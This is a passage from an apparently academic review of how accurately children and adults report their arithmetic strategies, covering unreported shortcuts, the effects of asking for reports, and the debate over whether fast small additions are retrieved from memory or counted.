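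The reply about children's willingness to report the shortcut is less complete, because children can gain confidence within a few trials. A child might try the shortcut cautiously, see that nobody objects, and admit to it on the fourth attempt. The weekly gaps in the experiment help to test this. When children in the blocked condition returned a week after first reporting the shortcut, fewer than 35% of them used it on any of the first four trials. By the end of the session more than 90% were using it again, and most had first used it for a while without reporting it. Caution is a poor explanation for this second period of unreported use, because a child who had reported the shortcut the week before already knew that the experimenter would accept it.

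Children could also have misunderstood the question. The problem reads like a set of instructions, so a child asked "How did you solve it?" may answer by reading them back as "eighteen, plus five, minus five." Children may also have repeated their usual answer out of habit, without thinking about the trial they had just finished, because they had described adding and subtracting many times before they discovered the shortcut. Habit fits quite well with the fact that they went back to using the shortcut without reporting it each week, since each session began with several trials on which they really had calculated.

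If habit is the right explanation, the children may have noticed that the fives cancelled and still given their stock answer. The experiment cannot rule this out, because its only measure of awareness is the report itself. Whatever the explanation, the reports on these trials were almost certainly inaccurate, because the children said they had calculated and their response times indicate that they had not.

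How much the children understood is also uncertain. In the blocked condition the first number was the correct answer to every problem, so a child could have learned to say it without seeing why it was right. In the final session, children from this condition applied the shortcut to 65% of the new problems on which it worked and 66% of those on which it failed. Children from the mixed condition were more selective, applying it to 38% and 28% respectively. At least some children in the blocked condition may therefore have been following a cruder rule than the principle of inversion. This weakens the claim that they had an unconscious mathematical insight, though a child who only repeats the first number has not calculated either.

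### Whether four seconds is the right limit

The classification depends on treating every answer given within 4 seconds as too fast to have been calculated. A quick child might calculate 18 + 2 − 2 in that time, particularly one who remembers that 18 and 2 make 20. The researchers would then have mistaken a true report of calculation for a false one.

The response times suggest that few answers were ambiguous, so the exact limit matters little for most trials. According to Siegler and Araya, 92% of answers to inversion problems took either at most 4 seconds or at least 8, with roughly equal numbers in the two groups. If the children had varied only in how fast they calculated, many more times should have fallen between 4 and 8 seconds. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) gives a slightly different rule, which counts a trial as computation only if it took at least 8 seconds.

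As further evidence, Siegler and Araya report that observers saw signs of calculation on 80% of the trials classified as computation and on none of those classified as the shortcut. The 80% is good evidence that slow answers came from calculating. The zero may be weaker evidence, because under the rules in Siegler's 2006 paper, a trial counts as a shortcut, reported or not, only if the child showed no sign of calculating. The figure would then be zero by definition.

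The fall from 12 seconds to 2.7 is also partly a result of how Siegler and Stern identified each child's first unreported shortcut. They looked for an answer within 4 seconds, so the average on that trial had to be below 4. A child who happened to calculate unusually quickly could have met this criterion too, but should then have been slow again on the next trials. In the blocked condition, most children kept answering quickly on the next three.

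Children may instead have begun to calculate, noticed after a second or two that the fives cancelled, and stopped. Their claim to have calculated would then be partly true. Such trials should take a little longer than trials on which the child used the shortcut immediately. Response times did not differ between unreported and reported shortcuts, which counts against this explanation.

The evidence makes it unlikely that the 4-second limit created the main result, though the limit may well have misclassified some trials, especially those with small numbers.

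### Two comparisons with adults

Eaves, Gilmore and Attridge (2020), in *Investigating the role of attention in the identification of associativity shortcuts*, looked for a similar change in adults but interpreted the mismatches in the opposite way. Their problems had the form A + B − C, and subtracting first helped on half of them. In 16 + 47 − 45, for example, 47 − 45 leaves only 16 + 2. A computer program compared each person's times on these problems with their times on problems where subtracting first offered little advantage. When the person became clearly and repeatedly faster on the first kind than on the second, the program recorded that they had found the shortcut. The researchers asked about strategies only at the end, because they feared that asking after every problem would hint that a better method existed.

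In the first experiment, 76 of the 108 adults showed this change in speed, but 15 of the 76 did not report finding the shortcut. The second experiment had 13 such people. By the reasoning that Siegler and Stern applied to children, these adults had used the shortcut unconsciously. Eaves and colleagues instead treated these cases as false alarms. They had seen four similar cases in a pilot study, and trusted the reports because the participants described their methods clearly, in detail and with certainty. They suggested that these people might have become faster on one type of problem without changing their method.

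Both decisions are defensible, because the two shortcuts remove different amounts of work. A child who uses the inversion shortcut has nothing left to calculate, so the response time drops to almost nothing. An adult who subtracts first still has two calculations to do, and ordinary practice could produce a similar, smaller reduction in time. However, the adults' reports covered more than 40 problems at once, and Ericsson and Simon distrusted reports of that kind. Some of the 28 adults may have used the shortcut for a while and forgotten it by the interview.

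In another task, adults who found a shortcut could nearly always report it. *How to investigate insight* (Haider and Rose, 2007) describes a puzzle in which people use fixed rules to reduce a row of digits to a single answer, two digits at a time, entering five responses per row. The last two responses always mirror the two before them, so the second response is also the final answer, but people aren't told this. Some people's response times drop abruptly during practice, and about 95% of those people can describe the pattern afterwards.

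This is compatible with the results with children, because the interviews came too late to detect a delay of a few trials. Even when researchers interrupted people soon after response times dropped, they waited for three fast responses in a row. After about that many trials, half the children in the blocked condition were reporting their shortcut.

Haider and Rose also suggest how people become able to report a discovery. In one experiment, more people found the regularity when there was a longer pause before each new digit, but only if they were allowed to respond during the pause. Haider and Rose think that people surprised themselves by responding correctly before the digit appeared, and then looked for the reason. Similarly, a second grader who suddenly answered in under 3 seconds may have wondered why and then noticed that the fives cancelled. If so, the child's first correct report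 was true, but the child inferred it from their own speed.

### A rule for when a method can be reported

Siegler and Araya proposed a simpler mechanism in a computer simulation called SCADS*. It extends SCADS, the Strategy Choice and Discovery Simulation, which Shrager and Siegler published in 1998. The program starts with procedures for adding and subtracting, and with the rule that any number minus itself is zero. At first it works through each problem from left to right. With practice, calculation takes up less of its capacity, and it can stop partway through and switch to another approach. It first stops after adding A and B, which looks like negation. Later it stops sooner, and eventually it compares the last two numbers before calculating anything. Its response times then drop suddenly, although the changes that led to the drop were gradual.

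A separate rule determines whether the program can report a method. In Siegler's version, the program multiplies the number of times it has used the method by the method's average duration:

reportability = number of uses × average duration

The program can describe the method only when this product exceeds a threshold, which varies randomly from trial to trial. The idea is that people find a method easier to describe if it takes longer or they have used it more often.

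Suppose, with invented numbers, the threshold stays at 9, computation takes 12 seconds and the shortcut takes 2.5. Computation scores 12 on its first use, so the program can report it immediately. The shortcut's score rises by 2.5 with each use, reaching 7.5 on the third and 10 on the fourth, when the program first reports it. An observer would see three fast answers without a report of the shortcut, then a fourth with one.

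If the threshold on the first trial happened to be only 2, the program would report the shortcut at once. In the blocked condition, it reported the shortcut without any earlier unreported use in 30% of runs, whereas little more than 10% of children did so. Siegler and Araya suggest that the program did this too often because they let the threshold fall too low. The simulation otherwise matched the children reasonably well. Unreported shortcuts made up almost 60% of the three trials before the first reported one, compared with 80% for the children, and 7% of all trials, compared with 9% for the children.

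In their chapter, Siegler and Araya base the rule on the duration of the longest single step instead of the average for the whole method. The effect is similar because the longest step in computation is several seconds of counting, while the shortcut needs only a quick comparison of two numbers.

The simulation shows that a rule of this kind could produce the delay. It is weak evidence that children's reports depend on such a rule, because Siegler and Araya added the rule to reproduce the delay. The rule also does not explain why a child who cannot describe the shortcut claims to have calculated, when "I don't know" would be more accurate.

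The children who counted aloud are harder to explain with the rule. Counting "6, 7, 8, 9" takes a young child several seconds, and in SCADS* any method with steps this slow can be reported from its first use. Yet some children in Siegler and Jenkins's study counted up from the larger number and then said they had counted from one, a mistake that speed cannot explain. They may not have seen the new way of counting as different from the old one, or they may have described their method as they had many times before. Either explanation could also apply to some of the second graders, and both suggest that a child's report is least reliable just after the child changes methods.

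## What asking for a report does to adults and children

The second graders in Siegler and Stern's experiment had to explain their method after every problem, so the results cannot show how they would have worked if nobody had asked. Research on adults has the same limitation, which matters more there because the main evidence that adults still calculate small sums is their own reports.

### Adults who say they calculate

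Theorists long assumed that adults always retrieve the answers to single-digit problems from memory, so they looked there for the cause of the problem-size effect. Some argued that searching a mental table of answers takes longer when the numbers are larger, and others that people get less practice with larger problems. LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996), in *Selection of procedures in mental addition*, proposed instead that adults, like children, sometimes calculate. They concluded that the problem-size effect in addition comes mainly from the procedures people use when the sum is greater than 10.

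For example, suppose an adult takes 0.8 seconds to retrieve any answer and 1.6 seconds to calculate one. If the adult calculates on 10% of small problems and 40% of large ones, the average times are 0.88 and 1.12 seconds. The difference disappears when a researcher looks only at trials where the adult reports retrieval, because these all take 0.8 seconds.

False reports could also shrink the difference. If adults retrieved every answer but said "I worked it out" whenever retrieval was slow, setting those trials aside would remove the slowest retrievals, most of them on large problems. So, as with children, a test of the reports has to check whether response times follow the steps of the particular procedure people report.

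Adults also report several procedures for multiplication. LeFevre, Bisanz and colleagues (1996), in *Multiple routes to solution of single-digit multiplication problems*, asked undergraduates how they had solved such problems. The students reported retrieval on about 80% of trials. On others they reported a rule (anything times 0 is 0), repeated addition (2 × 4 = 4 + 4), a number series (5, 10, 15 for 3 × 5) or a derived fact (6 × 7 = 6 × 6 + 6), which is a form of decomposition. These procedures should differ in speed, since applying the rule for zero may be as quick as retrieval, whereas the series for 3 × 5 has three steps.

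The students also took longer to retrieve answers to the problems that people were most likely to solve by procedures. LeFevre and colleagues took this as a sign that people's history of learning still affects how they remember multiplication facts. That fits Siegler's idea that an answer becomes easier to retrieve each time a person produces it correctly. But some of the trials that students described as retrieval may have been calculations, in which case the students calculated even more often than they said. If retrieval takes 0.9 seconds and calculation 1.8, and one in five "retrieval" trials on a hard problem was a calculation, the average for these trials rises to 1.08 seconds.

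Strategy reports can considerably change a study's conclusions. Geary and Wiley (1991), in *Cognitive Addition*, gave 40 simple additions to 60 young and 60 elderly adults and recorded the strategy and time on each trial. The young adults were faster overall, but when Geary and Wiley analysed only the retrieval trials, they found no reliable age difference in the rate of retrieval itself. Without the strategy reports, the overall times might have suggested that memory for sums slows with age. The elderly group also used the more mature mix of strategies. These conclusions depend on classifying the trials correctly.

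### Instructions that favour one kind of answer

In 2001 Kirk and Ashcraft challenged this use of reports in *Telling Stories*. They repeated the work of LeFevre's group with added instructions that favoured either retrieval or procedures, and included a control group who solved the problems without reporting. Such instructions can lead people to report more retrieval or less, which *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects in arithmetic* warns is a problem when comparing percentages between studies. For example, Metcalfe (2010), in *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults*, says Canadian university students use procedures on up to 40% of basic additions, while the students in the multiplication studies reported them on only about 20% of trials. Differences in the experimenters' instructions may explain part of that gap.

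If reports shift when the instructions change, the instructions may have changed only what people said, in which case some reports are false. Or they may have changed how people solved the problems. Every report may then be true, but the results do not describe how people solve problems without those instructions. Response times can help to distinguish these explanations. In another invented example, retrieval again takes 0.8 seconds and calculation 1.6, and with neutral instructions people retrieve on 75% of trials and report this correctly.

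| Instructions | What they change | Reported retrieval | Average time, all trials | Average time, "I remembered" | Average time, "I calculated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | nothing | 75% | 1.00 s | 0.80 s | 1.60 s |
| Favour procedures | only the reports | 50% | 1.00 s | 0.80 s | 1.20 s |
| Favour procedures | the methods | 50% | 1.20 s | 0.80 s | 1.60 s |
| Favour retrieval | only the reports | 90% | 1.00 s | 0.93 s | 1.60 s |
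| Favour retrieval | the methods | 90% | 0.88 s | 0.80 s | 1.60 s |

If only the reports change, the average over all trials stays at 1 second, but the reported groups now mix trials solved by different methods. When instructions favour procedures, for example, half of the trials that people describe as calculated are quick retrievals, which lowers that group's average to 1.2 seconds. If the methods change, the overall average changes but the average for each group stays the same.

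Error rates can also help show whether instructions change how people solve problems or only what they report. People often calculate because they do not trust their memory of an answer. If instructions persuade them to retrieve it anyway, they should answer faster but make more mistakes on hard problems. If the instructions change only what they report, the error rate should stay the same.

Real results would be less tidy, because instructions can also make people more careful. Someone who checks every answer before speaking will be slower on all trials without having changed method. If people who report under neutral instructions match the silent group in both speed and accuracy, asking for a report has probably not changed their behaviour much. If they do not match, the silent group gives the better estimate of ordinary performance, but there are no reports to show which methods its members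 used.

Other research makes it plausible that instructions can change adults' methods. *Group differences in adult simple arithmetic* used the choice/no-choice method with undergraduates. The "good retrievers" could retrieve almost every answer, while the "not-so-good retrievers" retrieved fewer correct answers than the others. The "perfectionists" successfully used retrieval much less often when they were free to choose a strategy than when they were not. If perfectionists were told that most people remember these answers, they could easily retrieve more often, and their reports of retrieval would then be accurate.

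Reports also change when a method becomes harder to use. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, a lecture on memory research, describes experiments in which people judged whether sums such as 7 + 4 = 12 were correct. Most said that they either counted ("7, 8, 9, 10, 11") or remembered the answer. When they had to do a second task at the same time, fewer people reported counting and more reported remembering the answer. The same happened under articulatory suppression, in which people repeat something aloud, which makes it harder to count under their breath. Since counting had become harder, the simplest explanation is that some people stopped doing it. A few may have kept counting without noticing it under the extra load.

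A change in how a problem looks is harder to interpret. Metcalfe notes that people report many more procedures for "six + seven" than for "6 + 7". To find out why, he familiarised people with some problems in words, such as "three + four" and "six + nine", and then tested them on new combinations of the same words, such as "four + six". This exposure led them to report more retrieval on the new problems. Metcalfe concluded that a familiar-looking problem encourages people to try their memory. But familiarity could also affect the report directly, by making people more inclined to say "I just knew it".

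### Adults who find arithmetic harder

Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003), in *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is*, examined which adults are affected by being asked for a report. They gave 64 adults single-digit multiplication problems, sometimes telling them to be fast and sometimes to be accurate. Half the adults also reported how they solved the problems.

Adults with low arithmetic fluency (speed and accuracy at arithmetic) responded more slowly and made fewer errors when they had to report their strategies. Reporting did not change the performance of adults with average or high fluency. The instructions about speed and accuracy also affected low-fluency adults more than the others, but only when they had to report. Asking for a report therefore seems to have made these adults more responsive to the experimenter's other requests.

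This is good evidence that asking for a report can change what some people do, since a change only in how they described their methods would not affect speed or accuracy. The adults may have chosen more reliable procedures when they expected to describe them, or they may have used their usual methods more carefully. Either would make them slower and more accurate.

The lack of change among the other adults is less conclusive. If the three fluency groups were about the same size, each had only 10 or 11 people who reported and as many who did not. A comparison that small can easily miss a modest effect. Fluent adults who already answer most problems correctly also have little room to become more accurate.

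The results are fairly reassuring for the claim that adults calculate. If asking for a report made people calculate, fluent adults should have slowed down too, unless they switched to procedures as quick as retrieval. Asking may still have led to more use of procedures in studies where many of the students were less fluent. The averages from those studies would then overstate how often the students calculate when no one asks for a report.

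Reactivity of this kind also distorts comparisons between groups. According to *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects in arithmetic*, collecting strategy reports may exaggerate performance differences between skilled and less skilled people. For example, if fluent adults take 1.0 seconds with or without a report, and less fluent adults take 1.4 seconds without one but 1.7 with one, reporting widens the gap in speed from 0.4 to 0.7 seconds. Smith-Chant and LeFevre's results imply the opposite for accuracy. Less fluent adults made fewer errors when they reported, so a study with reports could make them look both slower and more accurate than they are.

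The effect of asking for a report may depend on confidence as well as skill. In *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, Double and Birney (2019) describe one of their experiments, in which older adults solved reasoning puzzles and some rated their confidence after each one. Giving ratings improved the scores of people who were confident in their reasoning and lowered the scores of those who were not, even after controlling for ability. In later experiments, the effect depended partly on whether the rating scale contained the word "confident". Rating confidence is different from reporting a strategy, so this result does not explain what happened in multiplication. But it shows that a brief question after each problem can help some people and hinder others, a difference that would not show in an average over everyone.

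### Children with and without the question

The studies of adults suggest that asking for reports might affect children especially strongly, since most are still learning the arithmetic that researchers ask about. Robinson tested this in the 2001 subtraction study that also found a low rate of retrieval among fifth graders. Robinson compared children in Grades 1, 3 and 5 who gave no reports, retrospective reports or concurrent reports, and supported using reports to study children's subtraction. However, Cooney and Ladd had found in 1992 that the method of collecting reports influenced children's mental arithmetic.

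Comparing children who speak while they work, children who report afterwards, and children who stay silent can separate two effects that a simple comparison of reporting and silence would combine. If only the children who speak while they work are slower than the silent group, the effort of speaking is the likely cause. If the children who report afterwards also differ from the silent group, expecting to be asked must have changed how they solved the problem, because they had already answered before they reported anything.

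Asking for reports could change how children solve problems even if the asked and silent groups have equal average response times. The question might lead one child to replace counting from one with the faster min strategy, and another to count an answer they would normally have remembered. The first child would speed up and the second would slow down, which could leave the group's average unchanged. Error rates and the spread of response times might reveal such a change, but researchers cannot ask the silent children what they did.

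Conflicting results about children are not very surprising, because the effect of reporting could depend on the child's skill, the difficulty of the problems and the wording of the question. Finding no effect on simple subtraction does not rule one out for longer calculations. Differences in skill are especially large between first and fifth grade. For a first grader who has to count to solve 9 − 2, the problem is as demanding as one with larger numbers would be for a fifth grader.

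Repeatedly asking children how they solved problems might also help them discover new methods, because explaining an answer gives them a chance to think about it. If this happened in Siegler and Stern's experiment, the children may have found the shortcut sooner than they would have in an ordinary classroom. This effect would not by itself explain why children in the blocked condition reported the shortcut sooner after first using it than children in the mixed condition, since both groups answered the same question after every problem. Comparing two groups that both report is therefore safer than estimating how often children use a method when nobody asks.

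### Thinking aloud compared with explaining

The largest body of evidence on reactivity comes from concurrent reports. In *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently. The analysis tested a model that Ericsson himself had developed with Simon.

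The model predicts that the effect depends on what the experimenter asks for. If people only say aloud what they are already thinking, their accuracy should not change. If they have to explain their thoughts or describe particular kinds of information, they must think about something extra, which can change how they do the task.

The combined results supported the prediction. For neutral thinking aloud, the correlation between speaking and performance was r = −.03, which Fox and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. In two groups of equal size, a correlation can be converted into a difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary:

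d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

This gives a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. If half the people in such a comparison solved a problem, about 48.5% of those who thought aloud would have solved it, compared with 51.5% of those who stayed silent. Instructions to describe or explain, by contrast, reliably improved performance.

Small differences in wording can therefore matter. Russo and colleagues told students to think aloud and said "Please tell me what you are thinking" to any who fell silent for more than a few seconds. Both requests are neutral under Ericsson and Simon's model. In another condition, the students watched a replay of their eye movements and had to explain why they had looked where they did. Russo and colleagues themselves called this instruction improper because it invites people to theorise.

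Arithmetic researchers usually ask "How did you solve it?" after the person has answered. The meta-analysis covered only reports given during a task, so its near-zero result is not direct evidence about this question. The finding that descriptions improve performance may be the closer parallel, because the question asks people to describe a method. That finding is consistent with Smith-Chant and LeFevre's observation that less fluent adults became more accurate when they had to describe their solutions.

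An average close to zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. Russo and colleagues found that thinking aloud had no significant effect on accuracy across their four tasks combined, but it lowered accuracy in addition by 14 percentage points and raised it by 20 points when students chose between two gambles.

The loss in addition may reflect the task's heavy memory load. The students had to add one column at a time from right to left, without going back, while remembering the digits they had already worked out. Speaking would have competed with this. Ericsson and Simon had warned that speaking can disrupt such tasks, so this loss, unlike the gain with the gambles, does not contradict their model.

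Each figure from this experiment also came from only six students, who solved 45 problems each. Every student took part in all the main conditions but did a different task in each, so the addition scores being compared came from different students. The size of the 14-point loss is therefore uncertain, even though the difference was statistically reliable. Double and Birney describe a 2010 study by Fox and Charness in which thinking aloud had no effect on mental multiplication but raised older adults' scores on a test of reasoning with patterns by the equivalent of 11 IQ points. It had no such effect on younger adults. Even neutral wording can evidently change performance for some people on some tasks.

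Russo and colleagues considered several reasons why speaking might help or harm performance. Speaking uses mental resources, but hearing a partial result aloud can make it easier to remember. People may also learn more by reflecting on what they do, or try harder because someone will hear their mistakes. The researchers could not tell which of these effects had occurred in their experiment. Trying harder would fit the less fluent adults in Smith-Chant and LeFevre's study, who became slower and more accurate.

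Reporting after the answer did not remove the problem. The retrospective conditions mostly changed accuracy in the same direction as thinking aloud, and for addition none of their error rates differed reliably from the think-aloud rate. The students knew they would have to report, so they may have tried to memorise parts of the calculation, which would increase the already heavy load of mental addition.

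All the methods in the meta-analysis tended to make people slower. Russo and colleagues said longer response times are seldom important, because few theories predict times precisely for tasks that last more than a few seconds. Theories of simple arithmetic do predict times precisely. In Russo and colleagues' addition task, thinking aloud increased the average time from 14.8 to 15.9 seconds. The increase was not statistically reliable, but 1.1 seconds is longer than a first grader in Groen and Parkman's study needed for two counts.

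The effect of such a delay depends on whether it occurs once per problem or at every count. If a concurrent report adds the same delay to every problem, it increases *a* in the min model but leaves *b*, the time for each count, unchanged, so a researcher can still see the counting pattern. If saying each count aloud slows it, *b* increases too. The times will still rise in a straight line, but the researcher will underestimate how fast the child counts silently.

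### Choosing when and how to ask

For simple arithmetic, a neutral question straight after the answer is reasonable. The child or adult can calculate without speaking, and the method is still recent enough to remember. The experimenter should avoid suggesting that either memory or calculation is better or more usual. An open question also seems safer than a list of strategies. In the memory study *Stimulus novelty, task demands, and strategy use in episodic memory*, people who repeatedly answered open questions about their strategies recalled as much as people who did not. An earlier study had linked repeated reports from a list to better performance. But the open answers had become less detailed by the fifth round, so a long session may produce poorer reports even if it does not change performance.

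Researchers should also consider how much detail they need. In a study by Russo and colleagues, students who saw only their answer when reporting how they had done an addition mentioned about 80% fewer early steps than students who had thought aloud, but only 30% fewer final steps. A person may therefore remember the outline of a method after forgetting most of its steps. Russo and colleagues advised against showing the problem again to prompt the missing steps, especially for tasks such as addition, whose steps are easy to reconstruct.

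It is harder to prevent people from expecting the question. One solution is to ask only at the end of the session, which leaves the earlier trials largely undisturbed but relies on longer memory. In experiments on judging sums such as 7 + 4 = 12, people in one experiment described their strategies at the end and people in another did so after each trial. Their reports were very similar, which offers some reassurance about both approaches. If frequent questions had greatly changed how people worked, the two sets of reports should have differed. The comparison is less informative about people who switch methods from one problem to the next, because researchers cannot tell from a single answer at the end on which trials those people used counting.

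Russo and colleagues recommended including a silent group whenever possible and comparing its speed and accuracy with those of the people who report. Smith-Chant and LeFevre's results suggest making this comparison separately at each skill level. Otherwise a large majority of fluent adults, whose performance hardly changes, could hide a substantial effect on the few who find the problems difficult.

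## Fast answers: remembered or counted without noticing

People can report only the steps they noticed, even when asked a neutral question straight after answering. Adults who have just solved 3 + 2 usually say something like "I just knew it", and most psychologists have believed them, partly because the answers come quickly. But a group of psychologists in Geneva and Lausanne argues that many adults count to such answers in steps too fast to notice, then mistake the result for a memory. If the group is right, many reports of retrieval are wrong, and short response times are not evidence that the reports are accurate.

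### A small rise with every unit

Barrouillet and Thevenot had 91 students solve the 16 additions from 1 + 1 to 4 + 4, six times each. The students answered doubles such as 3 + 3 fastest. On the other twelve problems, average times rose by 16 milliseconds for each unit of the first number and by 23 milliseconds for each unit of the second. The sum of the two numbers predicted the times best, with a correlation of .89 and an increase of about 20 milliseconds per unit. For example, 2 + 1 took 673 milliseconds and 3 + 2 took 709.

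Groen and Parkman had judged a slope of this size too shallow for counting, because adults need about 150 milliseconds per number to count silently. Barrouillet and Thevenot replied that fast counting need not involve reciting numbers, even silently. They suggested that people scan a familiar number sequence, moving from its start to the first number and then forward by as many steps as the second number, so 3 + 2 takes five steps. Memory researchers had estimated that people can run through a newly learned list of words at about 40 milliseconds per word, and the number sequence is far better practised.

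Theories of retrieval usually attribute slower answers to problems that were harder to learn or come up less often. Barrouillet and Thevenot doubted that such differences could matter much among the easiest sums. The students took longer over 4 + 1 than over 3 + 1, although neither is hard. Frequency also seems too weak a cause. A word fifty times rarer than another takes only about 15 milliseconds longer to recognise, while the slowest of the twelve additions took 95 milliseconds longer than the fastest. Groen and Parkman's explanation, that adults occasionally fall back on the min strategy, also fitted less well, since the smaller number correlated with the times at only .67.

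For 15 of the 91 students, response times increased by no more than 5 milliseconds per unit of either number. These students were the fastest, averaging 629 milliseconds, compared with 761 milliseconds for the 44 students whose times rose with both numbers. Barrouillet and Thevenot therefore accept that some adults remember these answers. But they did not ask the students to report their strategies, so they could not rule out that some of the other students had counted slowly and knowingly on a few trials.

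### A rise among people who say they remember

Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, filled this gap. They gave 90 students all 81 additions from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, six times each. A week later, the students solved each problem once more and reported how they solved it. The researchers asked for reports only in this later session because they feared that asking would change the students' methods.

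They then picked out 51 students who reported retrieving all of the "very small" additions, those with two different numbers from 1 to 4. Across all sums up to 10, these students reported retrieval 98% of the time. Yet their response times rose most steeply on the easiest problems. If the reports were right, response times should have varied little, and any rise should have been weakest on those problems.

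| Problems | Examples | Extra time per unit of the sum | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small additions | 3 + 2, 4 + 1 | 47 ms | Fast count |
| A number above 4, plus 1 | 7 + 1, 1 + 8 | 7 ms | Naming the next number |
| Doubles up to 5 + 5 | 3 + 3 | 8 ms | Retrieval |
| Other sums up to 10 | 5 + 2, 6 + 4 | −5 ms | Retrieval |

Times climbed from 720 milliseconds for 2 + 1 to 918 for 4 + 3 and then levelled off, and problems such as 5 + 2 and 6 + 4 took about as long as 4 + 3. Students in the lowest third for working memory had a slope of 70 milliseconds on very small additions, compared with 29 for those in the highest third, but the two groups' slopes did not differ reliably on the other kinds of problem. Uittenhove and colleagues took this as a further sign that the process has several steps, because a small difference in speed at each step adds up over a longer count.

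They also proposed how the count might work. To solve 3 + 2, a person represents the 3 as three separate items and matches them to 1, 2 and 3 in the number sequence, then represents the 2 as two items and matches them to 4 and 5. People can attend to only about four items at once, so the method fails when either number is larger than that. It still works for 4 + 3 because the person deals with the two numbers one after the other.

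They explain the mistaken reports using Soar, a general theory of thinking by the psychologist Allen Newell. In Soar, steps lasting some tens of milliseconds run automatically until they produce a result, and the person becomes aware only of the result. At 47 milliseconds per step, the whole count for 3 + 2 would take about a quarter of a second. The person would notice only the answer, 5, so counting would feel the same as remembering.

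The slope was more than twice as steep as in the earlier study, although both studies tested university students on the same twelve problems. Mixing in harder problems might slow an automatic process somewhat, but the steeper slope could also mean that some students were counting slowly and knowingly.

### The case for memory

Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, argued that the data did not fit the counting model and that a model of retrieval could explain them as well. Their simplest objection is that problems with the same sum took different amounts of time. Under the counting model, both 4 + 1 and 3 + 2 should take five steps, but the 51 students averaged 795 milliseconds on 4 + 1 and 1 + 4, and 843 on 3 + 2 and 2 + 3. Across all twelve problems, those containing a 1 were 51 milliseconds faster than their sums predicted.

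A defender of counting could reply that people sometimes solve 4 + 1 by naming the next number. However, Uittenhove and colleagues had limited that rule to numbers above 4. If it also covers half of the very small additions, the evidence for counting comes only from the other six. The slope for those six was still 34 milliseconds, so the objection weakens the model but doesn't eliminate the rise in response times.

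Chen and Campbell also questioned the reports. The students had solved every problem six times before describing their methods, and practice makes people more likely to remember answers. Someone who calculated 4 + 3 in the first session might truthfully report retrieving the answer a week later, and the slow early trials would then count as retrieval. The students were also unusually slow for people who supposedly remembered the answers, averaging 821 milliseconds on very small additions, compared with 729 for 100 mostly Canadian adults in Chen and Campbell's own laboratory.

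By a rough estimate, hidden calculations could explain part of the slope but probably not all of it. Times rose by about 190 milliseconds between sums of 3 and sums of 7. Over all 81 additions, these students took about 500 milliseconds longer when they reported calculating than when they reported retrieving. At that difference, hidden calculations would have to be 38 percentage points more common at a sum of 7 than at a sum of 3 to produce the whole rise. Even if calculating took a full second longer than retrieving, they would have to be 19 points more common, which is a lot for people who later reported retrieving every one of these answers.

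The retrieval model that Chen and Campbell favour is one that Campbell published in 1995. In this model, seeing a problem activates the right fact in memory and also similar facts, which compete with it and slow it down. Facts compete more strongly when their answers are close in size, and the model measures closeness as

similarity = log[L / (L − S)]

where L is the larger answer and S the smaller. For answers of 3 and 4 this gives log 4, and for 8 and 9 it gives log 9. Neighbouring answers are therefore more alike when they are large, so larger sums face more competition and take longer to retrieve, although nobody counts anything. When Chen and Campbell ran the model on the twelve very small additions, its predictions correlated at .96 with the students' times.

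This shows that response times can rise steadily without counting. It is weaker evidence that the students retrieved the answers, because almost any model in which times rise steadily will fit twelve averages that also rise steadily. The sum alone correlated with those averages at about .95. Neither the retrieval model nor the counting model reproduced the speed advantage of problems containing a 1.

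The objection from practice is harder to answer. If people use the same procedure for 4 + 3 and 3 + 2, practising one should speed up the other. In experiments that Campbell and Beech published in 2014, and in several later ones, practising some additions did not speed up others, unless the problems involved adding 0. Practice did carry over in a task of counting through the alphabet, such as B + 5 = G, so the method can detect a shared counting procedure. People also became clearly faster even on problems such as 4 + 1 when the same problem came up again, so they had not simply reached their limit.

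### Whether the rise stops at four

The counting model's most distinctive prediction is that response times should stop rising once one of the numbers is above 4. Chen and Campbell claimed that this boundary came from how Uittenhove and colleagues had grouped the problems. When they set aside problems containing a 1 and plotted the others by sum, times rose in an almost perfect line from 5 to 8, at 45 milliseconds per unit, with no break where problems such as 5 + 3 came in. Times fell only at sums of 9 and 10. They explained that sums to 10 are especially well known, and suggested that sums to 9 might benefit from being close to them.

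Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*, replied that the boundary disappears only if the sums to 9 and the sums to 10 are both left out. Without the sums to 10, the slope for problems such as 5 + 2 and 6 + 3 was 1 millisecond, still flat. The critics' case therefore depends on excluding the sums to 9, and they had not explained how one fact in memory would benefit from a well-known neighbour. Thevenot and Barrouillet added that sums to 11 should benefit equally, yet the students were much slower on them. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the students reported calculating most answers above 10.

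The reply on the sums of 9 is convincing. Without sums of 9 and 10, the only problems left with a number above 4 and no 1 are those with sums of 7 or 8, which is too short a range to show whether times are still rising. Chen and Campbell's own Canadian data also suggest a plateau. Average times were 775 milliseconds for sums of 8, 784 for sums of 9 and 765 for sums of 10. The interference model predicts that times keep rising with the sum, except in the special case of 10.

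The rejoinder did not answer the objections about 4 + 1, the late reports or the lack of transfer from practice, so neither side's model explains all the results. A retrieval model has trouble explaining why response times rise over the easiest problems and then level off, and a counting model has trouble explaining why practice on particular problems does not improve the procedure in general.

### The plus sign

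The dispute began in 2012 with a different kind of experiment, in which Fayol and Thevenot showed people the operation sign 150 milliseconds before the numbers. This made addition and subtraction 40 to 60 milliseconds faster but did not speed up multiplication. A plus sign cannot call up the answer to 3 + 2 before the person sees the numbers, but it might start a general procedure for adding. Fayol and Thevenot concluded that skilled adults add by a procedure but remember their multiplication tables.

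When Chen and Campbell tried the same method with 144 Chinese and Canadian adults, seeing the sign early helped with multiplication as well. It also sped up answers to doubles by 26 milliseconds, although both sides believe that adults retrieve these answers from memory. An early sign may leave people with less to read once the numbers appear. This effect is poor evidence of counting unless the original difference between addition and multiplication proves more repeatable.

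### Arithmetic with letters

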